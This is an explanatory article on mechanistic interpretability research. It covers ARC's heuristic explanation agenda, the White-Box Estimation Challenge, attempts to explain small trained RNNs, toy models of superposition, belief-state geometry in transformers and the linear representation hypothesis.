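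An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Under this version, for any training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that follows the same training run and builds up $\pi$ as the weights change. The explaining algorithm may take about as long as training, so in ARC's example a developer would pay for roughly two training runs instead of one. The estimator then has to be accurate on average over training runs, and it does not have to verify that $\pi$ is true.

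These claims are very strong. Wu and colleagues point out that the general conjecture would make it possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without playing any games.

The principle rests on the intuition that a pattern too striking to be chance must have a reason. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes one case of this precise. It concerns reversible circuits with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, so the expected number of such cases would be about $2^n$. A circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence, with a probability of roughly $e^{-2^n}$.

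The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must accept some explanation for every such circuit and reject every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. Because the program may be wrong about the remaining 1%, the explanation need not be a proof. If the program could never be wrong, every such circuit would have a short proof of the property, which most complexity theorists think is too much to expect. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and even if it is true, it guarantees only that the explanations exist.

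### Finding the explanations

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, became sceptical of the agenda. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. One objection concerns how an explanation-finding algorithm should allocate its limited capacity. Under ARC's plan, the algorithm should build up the explanation piece by piece within a compute budget, and a measure of explanation quality should reflect how much each thing matters, without anyone separating in advance what needs explaining from what does not. Matolcsi says that solving this allocation problem is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but that it seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it.

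ARC had already identified the same weak point in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk because there is no simple intuitive reason to think it tractable. Matolcsi also recalls, in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, being unable to tell outsiders what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument was supposed to be.

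The matching sampling principle answers that last question, at least for estimating averages. An explanation is a string of limited length, and it is good enough if an estimator given that string does as well as sampling. Another reply from within ARC is that the work could be worthwhile even if the full plan fails, since a theory of heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something.

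Neither reply solves the allocation problem, and the results on random networks don't test whether an algorithm can solve it. In a wide random network, only the low-order cumulants matter, so the algorithm can track the same ones every time. ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become much more important in a trained network, and the algorithm would need a way to identify them.

### A contest on deeper networks

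ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows. In May 2026 it opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which hosts programming contests. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

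According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods so far have tended to be variations of sampling rather than methods that avoid running the network. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed enough compute for roughly 65,000 forward passes.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, which the participant jamesrahenry compiled with help from a language model, collects the entrants' own explanations. One entrant found that the gain from third-order cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB. The same entrant traced part of the problem to errors in the estimated means, which accumulate over 32 layers because each layer passes them on without reducing them.

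The strongest published entries ran the network on chosen inputs. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread input directions, the same for every network, and scored 4.2 times better than a plain sampling reference. The directions are not random, but the method still gets its answer from the network's outputs on them. Deduction was useful mainly as an aid to running the network. One entrant calculated the averages at layer 6 analytically and used them to correct the sampled results, which improved accuracy by a factor of about 2.4.

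The leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entries, but their creators had not publicly described them when the census appeared. At that accuracy, a good score could come partly from matching random noise in the reference values. The organisers planned to re-run entries on unseen networks, but had not finished doing so for Phase 1 when Phase 2 began.

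For Phase 2, AIcrowd chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowers the conjectured limit on third-order error by a factor of 512. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines a form of covariance propagation, weighted at 75%, with sampling, weighted at 25%. It reports a score about 25% better than its baseline on the public test networks. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

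Phase 1 entrants had a cash incentive, and often a language model to help them, but did not publish a good enough mechanistic estimator for networks this deep and narrow. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that such an estimator exists.

### Trained networks

Wu and colleagues' guarantees do not extend to trained networks. ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case because training starts from one. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. One idea is to explain the trained weights as a plausible random sample from a more structured distribution, though ARC does not think this works quite as stated.

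Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so an optimiser can train on the estimate directly. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the network being trained soon stopped being random. They also report that Fischer and colleagues (2022) used a second-order version to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Neither experiment shows that the method can estimate a trained network's behaviour with less compute than sampling.

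In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the second set of weights. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work there, because training can make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC's alternative treats the network as a polynomial in its inputs and includes the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The average depends on an infinite sum built from those coefficients. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wide compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for narrower hidden layers.

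## A trained network of 432 parameters that is still not understood

ARC has also tried to explain trained networks, some of them very small. Its *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton wrote up in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers studied at length has 432 parameters, and they have not been able to explain why it gives the right answer 95.3% of the time.

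Both networks belong to a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 2.0), the network should pick out the position of 1.2. The members of this family are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step. An RNN carries information forward in a hidden state, here a vector of $d$ ReLU neurons:

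$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad \mathrm{logits}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

At each step, $W^{hi}$ feeds in the next number $x_t$, and $W^{hh}$ mixes the neurons' previous values. After all $n$ numbers, $W^{oh}$ turns the hidden state into one logit per position, and the position with the largest logit is the network's answer. The three matrices hold $d+d^2+nd$ weights, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers. The input numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

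### Full understanding as a number of bits

ARC scores explanations in bits, as it did for the Boolean circuit, and calls this method surprise accounting. A low score doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because somebody might find a lower one. ARC therefore compares the score, or total surprise, with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Picking out the one network in $2^k$ that works takes $k$ bits of optimisation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when a mechanistic estimate of its performance has a total surprise no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

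The Boolean circuit meets this standard. ARC chose its top half at random, so there was no structure to find beyond what the 23-bit explanation describes. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a trained network, but the upper limit for this one is 13,824 bits, the size of 432 weights stored as 32-bit numbers.

Matching random sampling is usually easier than fully understanding a network. ARC now works mainly on matching sampling, because it matters more for estimating the probability of rare failures.

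### The 10-parameter network

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let $\Delta$ be the logit for $x_1$ minus the logit for $x_0$. The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_0>x_1$ and negative when $x_0<x_1$.

ARC first rescales the two hidden neurons so that their input weights are exactly $+1$ and $-1$, which doesn't change the network's output. Call the neurons $A$ and $B$. The signs of the output weights mean that $\Delta=vB-uA$ for some positive $u$ and $v$. The other weights can be written as

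$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0<p,s\le1\le q,r.$$

Suppose $x_0$ is positive. After the first step $A=x_0$ and $B=0$, and after the second

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-p\,x_0),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(r\,x_0-x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is below $p\,x_0$, only $B$ is active, so $\Delta$ is positive and the answer is correct. If $x_1$ is above $r\,x_0$, only $A$ is active, so $\Delta$ is negative, which is also correct. Between these limits both neurons are active and

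$$\Delta=(up+vr)\,x_0-(u+v)\,x_1.$$

Here the network switches its answer exactly at $x_0=x_1$ only if the two coefficients are equal. A negative $x_0$ gives three more cases in the same way. The plane of possible inputs therefore splits into six wedges that meet at the origin, and $\Delta$ is linear on each. Four of the wedges contain no errors.

In the other two wedges, training has made the coefficients equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the line $x_0=x_1$. This leaves one sliver of wrong answers among the positive numbers and another among the negative ones, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full circle:

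$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

The measured rate is very close to this. The calculation takes a few operations and no forward passes, while matching its precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four entries of $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size. It adds 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four error-free wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. The calculation leaves almost nothing unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. (The 4 bits look unnecessary, since the sizes of the entries of $W^{hh}$ already determine those comparisons, but removing them would only reduce the total to 36.)

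ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that selected this network, because training probably had to push the coefficients close to equality to get so few errors. Nobody has measured that optimisation separately, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on this judgement. The analysis also shows that setting $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ to 1 and making $u$ equal to $v$ gives a network that is always right.

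### More steps, more linear regions

Checking the wedges one by one worked because there were only six. Any ReLU network without other nonlinearities computes a function made of linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Take a function that two ReLU neurons can compute for $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac12\right).$$

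The tent function rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its graph has two linear pieces. Applying it twice gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Ten applications use 20 neurons and give 1,024 pieces. Twenty neurons in a single layer could give at most 21, because each adds at most one bend.

In an RNN, each number in the sequence adds a layer of depth. The 10-parameter network has two regions after its first number and six after its second. If each later number also tripled the count, a sequence of ten would give $2\times3^9=39{,}366$ regions. Even at one bit per region, the surprise would be far above the 13,824 bits that 432 weights can hold, so the explanation could not count as full understanding. Going through the regions would also take too much compute to compete with sampling. Exponential growth is a worst case, and a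 particular network may have far fewer regions, but ARC considers the 432-parameter network too deep for this method.

ARC already thought that a pure region-by-region check was inadequate for the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Its researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. They produced two mechanistic estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of compute. With these, they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this network meets the surprise-accounting standard, but the analysis let the researchers build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

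### What the neurons of the 432-parameter network do

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit of their own, with almost no input from the other 14. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

$$N_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(N_2+N_4),\qquad N_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-N_2-N_4).$$

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it:

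| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The sum is the running maximum, or zero if every number so far is negative. This follows from applying the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$ at every step.

Neurons 6 and 7 take their input almost entirely from this pair and from the latest number. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number, which after the third step is $1.2-0.3=0.9$. Neuron 6 does the same calculation but leaves out the number just before the latest. After the third step it leaves out 1.2, so the maximum is 0.5 and the neuron holds $0.5-0.3=0.2$. Neuron 1 combines the other four and leaves out the number two places before the latest.

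ARC calls such a quantity a leave-one-out maximum. It is useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC extended the pattern to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of the hand-built one, and ARC has not matched most of its neurons to neurons in that design. Five were easy to read because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and ARC hasn't dealt with the errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and it considers the explanation incomplete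 for that reason.

The number of weights is a poor guide to this difficulty. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 weights, about 19 times as many as the 432-parameter network, but only one attention layer. In a draft, Gabriel Wu at ARC estimates the transformer's accuracy by approximating the errors that the cubic proof bounds. These estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

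### The challenge and the attempts on it

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and match random sampling with the same compute. A method could get one network right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. Sampling takes little compute at this size. A forward pass uses about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs use about three million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

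Some readers tried to explain the network in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula that predicts the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in those values, though closer to 95% in some subsets. The commenter only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

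Martin Keane made more progress by setting every input except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. On these simplified sequences, the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the output matrix converts the hidden state's angle into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes whether the largest or second-largest number comes first. Keane also found that switching off almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so leaving some of them out of the explanation would be hard to justify.

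Someone then asked Keane to use this account to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a method that first records which ReLUs are active at each step. Once those are fixed, every step is linear, and all the steps after the second of the two numbers combine into one matrix. The matrix differs for each of the 90 ordered pairs of the ten positions. Keane wasn't sure he had done what was asked, and his method does not yet do it. The network makes no mistakes on the simplified sequences, so an account of them can't explain why it gets 4.7% of ordinary sequences wrong.

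As of late September 2026, ARC had announced no solution, and nobody else appears to have published one. ARC's later work includes methods for estimating averages of random products, and its prize contest uses random networks, not trained ones.

### Whether language models need this kind of understanding

ARC calls full understanding of these networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so a full account of one would have to explain how it does them. However, a language model might use a mechanism that is easier to explain. ARC's hand-built network is larger than the trained one and much easier to follow, so a network with more parameters than it needs might learn a simpler method. But a language model has to fit an enormous number of other tasks into the same weights, and it seems unlikely that all of its mechanisms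 would be easy to explain.

Nobody can yet make this kind of estimate for a large model. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives the example of GPT-5.6 solving maths problems generated at random from a simple distribution. Testing the model would show how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

*The Field at a Glance* attributes the field's shift towards partial understanding partly to disappointment with the ambitious approach. It argues that understanding the important parts of a model well enough to steer or edit them is "almost as good" and achievable. Partial work can produce findings. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered an RNN that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They found that it represents its plan for each square in channels associated with particular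 directions, and that several of its mechanisms resemble parts of a classic search algorithm. These findings help explain how the network plans, although they don't include a calculation of how often it will solve a puzzle.

Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what it is used for. Someone steering a model may only need to find one mechanism and check that changing it has the intended effect. Estimating how often a model fails is harder, because the failures may come from the part nobody has explained. ARC can say what five neurons of the 432-parameter network compute on a new sequence, but it can't work out from this how often the network is wrong.

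ARC's staff are unsure whether the fuller kind of understanding is achievable. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into better estimates. He thinks finding good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". A more hopeful reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a newer plan with a separate estimator for each compute budget, which seems to avoid the problem of allocating an explanation's limited capacity. ARC's executive director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below one half.

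## Two toy settings where the geometry of representations can be derived

The 432-parameter network shows how hard it is to work out what a network does from its trained weights. Another approach is to start from the data. If researchers know exactly how the training data is generated, they can sometimes calculate how a good predictor should arrange its internal vectors, then train a network and check whether it does so. Researchers have done this for data made of rarely active features and for tokens emitted by a hidden process. The calculations only predict what training will produce, so researchers still have to inspect a particular network to know whether it fits the prediction.

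### Why rare features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover them. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A high $S$ imitates language, where most features are absent most of the time. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King. The network computes

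$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with the same direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves like

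$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum is small when each feature has a vector of length 1. The second is a penalty for interference, the effect of one feature on the reading of another. This penalty is large enough that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, so it represents the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

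ReLU makes some of this interference free, because it turns negative readings into zero. Take two equally important features and a single dimension. The network could give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other. Or it could represent them in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$, which recovers both exactly unless they are active together. If each is active with probability $p$, the expected squared errors are

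$$\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}\ \text{(one feature dropped)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p^2}{3}\ \text{(opposite directions)}.$$

Sharing the dimension is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p=0.05$ its error is about 19 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues made this kind of comparison for features of unequal importance and found an abrupt switch between the options, both in the calculation and in trained networks.

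### Five features in a plane

With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two dimensions, the best solution the researchers found was a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. For vectors of length 1, the dot products are $\cos72°\approx0.309$ and $\cos144°\approx-0.809$. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel the interference between neighbours. If active features have the value 1, the network's outputs are:

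| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone is always identified correctly, but its reading is 0.691 instead of 1 because the bias lowers it too. Making the vectors about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.447 would restore the reading to 1. The trained networks do lengthen their vectors to compensate.

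In the last row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other. The value for each is $1-0.809-0.309=-0.118$, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so after the bias its output is 0.309, and the only nonzero output is for a feature that is absent. But only about 1% of inputs have exactly two active features that are not neighbours. A network that stored two of the five features and dropped the others would miss at least one active feature in 14% of inputs.

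The geometry depends on how often each feature occurs. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite vectors, which left the rare feature unrepresented. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Features that tend to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, since they would otherwise interfere often. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that some of this regularity is specific to the toy model.

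### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of around $1/\sqrt d$. In GPT-3, where $d$ is 12,288, that is about 0.009. The probability that the dot product exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$.

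Suppose someone draws $N$ random unit vectors. They form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed $\varepsilon$ is below

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\cdot2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}=N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

If $N=e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, this is below 1, so at least one possible draw contains no such pair. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a space of GPT-3's width has room for at least $e^{30.7}$, or about $2\times10^{13}$, directions. A stronger bound of $e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$, which *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) attributes to Kainen and Kůrková, raises that minimum to about $5\times10^{26}$.

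This result is purely geometric, so it can't show that training leads a network to use all these directions. It also limits interference only between pairs of features. If ten other features are active and each has an overlap of 0.1, the total interference can reach 1, which is as large as the signal. Keeping the total below 0.5 in the worst case requires overlaps below 0.05, and the stronger bound then guarantees only about 4.7 million directions.

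Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive how many dimensions are needed to represent $m$ features when up to $k$ are active at once. If a single dot product must recover each feature, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as $k^2\log m$. With nonlinear recovery, $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. They also show that a feature can be read along a different direction from the one that represents it. Two features with strongly correlated directions can therefore still be recovered perfectly, as long as each is read along a direction perpendicular to the one that represents the other.

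### Computing in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from those it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives $m$ yes-or-no features, few of them active at once, and must make the AND of every pair available. One neuron per pair would be enough, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 only when both features are 1, but 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

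Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron responds when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a pair of features, one averages the neurons connected to both. These neurons all respond when both features are active, but few respond otherwise, because other active features seldom fall into the same subsets. The number of neurons grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

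That figure leaves out logarithmic factors, which can be large. In the proof for the simplest case, where the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons is proportional to $(\log m)^8$. For 1,000 features, that factor is about five million, ten times the number of pairs of features. The construction therefore shows what is possible for very large $m$, but the savings at realistic sizes are uncertain.

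Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. Being able to read a feature from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that training put it there, or that later layers use it.

A layer can compute only a limited number of features this way. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network that must compute a chosen list of $m'$ ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. The weights have to specify which pairs are on the list and in what order, which takes about $m'\log m'$ bits. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, so if each stores a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. At GPT-3's width, this is roughly ten million features, ignoring constant factors, while at least $2\times10^{13}$ directions are available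 for storing them. The paper also gives a construction that comes close to the limit. The limit does not apply to computing every pair, because that list is always the same and the weights don't need to specify it.

Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on how they are trained. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network trained on squared error learned half of its 100 features perfectly and the rest not at all. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, the network learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that several mechanisms can explain a layer with far fewer neurons than features, so counting dimensions does not identify which mechanism the layer uses.

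### Keeping track of a hidden source

The toy models of superposition take the features as given. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) start instead from a process that generates tokens and ask what a network must represent to predict them. The process is a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another.

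An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state $\eta$, a row of probabilities with one entry for each hidden state. After each token, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, which equals the probability of seeing $x$.

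One of their examples is a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 knows that the 0 is equally likely to be the random bit or the fixed 0. Both should assign equal probability to 0 and 1 as the next token. If that token is 0, the first observer has seen 010 and the following token must be 0, whereas the second has seen 100 and it must be 1. An observer who had kept only the next-token probabilities could not tell the two histories apart. To predict well at every later step, a predictor needs to distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, and the belief state contains the information to do this.

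A theorem from computational mechanics, the theory behind this work, implies that the hidden state of an optimal recurrent network must carry this information. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test for transformers.

### A predicted fractal

Their main test used Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. A belief state is three probabilities that add to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. An observer with no information starts at the centre. After A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if B follows it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller one towards a corner, and the next token does the same to that smaller triangle. The beliefs after all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, which anyone can plot from the three matrices before training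 a network.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token. They ran it on the possible input sequences and used linear regression to find the best map from the 64 numbers at the last layer to the three probabilities. When plotted, the mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

Regression can find a pattern that isn't there, but several checks supported the result. A map fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When the belief states were randomly reassigned to different inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The match also improved gradually during training.

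In Mess3, a linear map can calculate the belief states from the next-token probabilities, so the network might represent only those probabilities. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) but not those between next-token probabilities ($R^2=0.31$). The full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

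The theory does not explain why the map is linear. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear arrangement is therefore an experimental finding about what training produces. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the network uses these representations to make its predictions.

### More complex sources and real language models

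Belief states quickly become too large to store as the number of parts in the source grows. Five independent sources, each with three hidden states, have $3^5=243$ joint states, so a joint belief varies in 242 dimensions. Tracking each source separately takes only $5\times2=10$ dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes, merged into a single stream of tokens with nothing to mark the parts. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations.

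Tracking the parts separately loses nothing only if they are independent once the tokens are known. When the researchers broke this condition, the networks still learned the separate version first, even though it was less accurate, and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves a related result, that beliefs about two agents that react to each other stay separable if they start out that way.

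*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) looked for the same geometry in six openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models were given 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov source without explanation. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and which of 40 sources produced the letters. For two of the four families of sources, the maps recovered more about the beliefs than next-token probabilities could explain.

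Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief represented at the last ten positions with a different one, and the model's predictions shifted to match it. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. But the belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and that part may be responsible for the shift. The researchers have not established whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions. They also chose sources that the models could predict well and that had distinctive geometry, so the result may not hold for other sources.

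### Natural language has no known source

Both derivations depend on information that nobody has for natural language. Predicting the pentagon requires knowing what the features are, how often each occurs, how often they occur together, and how much each matters to the loss. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively settle on properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

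Predicting the fractal requires knowing the hidden states and matrices. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can in principle generate any set of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states. The theory therefore applies to language in a formal sense, but without the matrices we can't derive a shape to compare with the activations. Even with them, calculating the belief states would soon become intractable. The beliefs would also have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what it would discard. Balcells and colleagues avoid these problems by testing real language models on artificial text.

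### Are features directions?

Without a known source, researchers have to assume some general form for representations in language models. The most common assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, under which an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

$$h=\sum_i x_i\,W_i.$$

The toy model of superposition represents features as directions by design. Elhage and colleagues argue that this should also be common in trained networks, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in one step. Early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Researchers have since found directions for many other features, including sentiment and refusal, and can change a model's behaviour by adding or removing these directions.

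*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the weak claim that some features are directions from the strong claim that all of them are. Plenty of evidence supports the weak claim. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

The best-known counterexamples are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. Numbering the days from 0 to 6, an idealised version puts day $k$ at

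$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Placing the days of the week along a single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are adjacent. On a circle, moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for this kind of calendar arithmetic. The circle's two coordinates could be described as two linear features, but neither means much alone, because the day depends on both.

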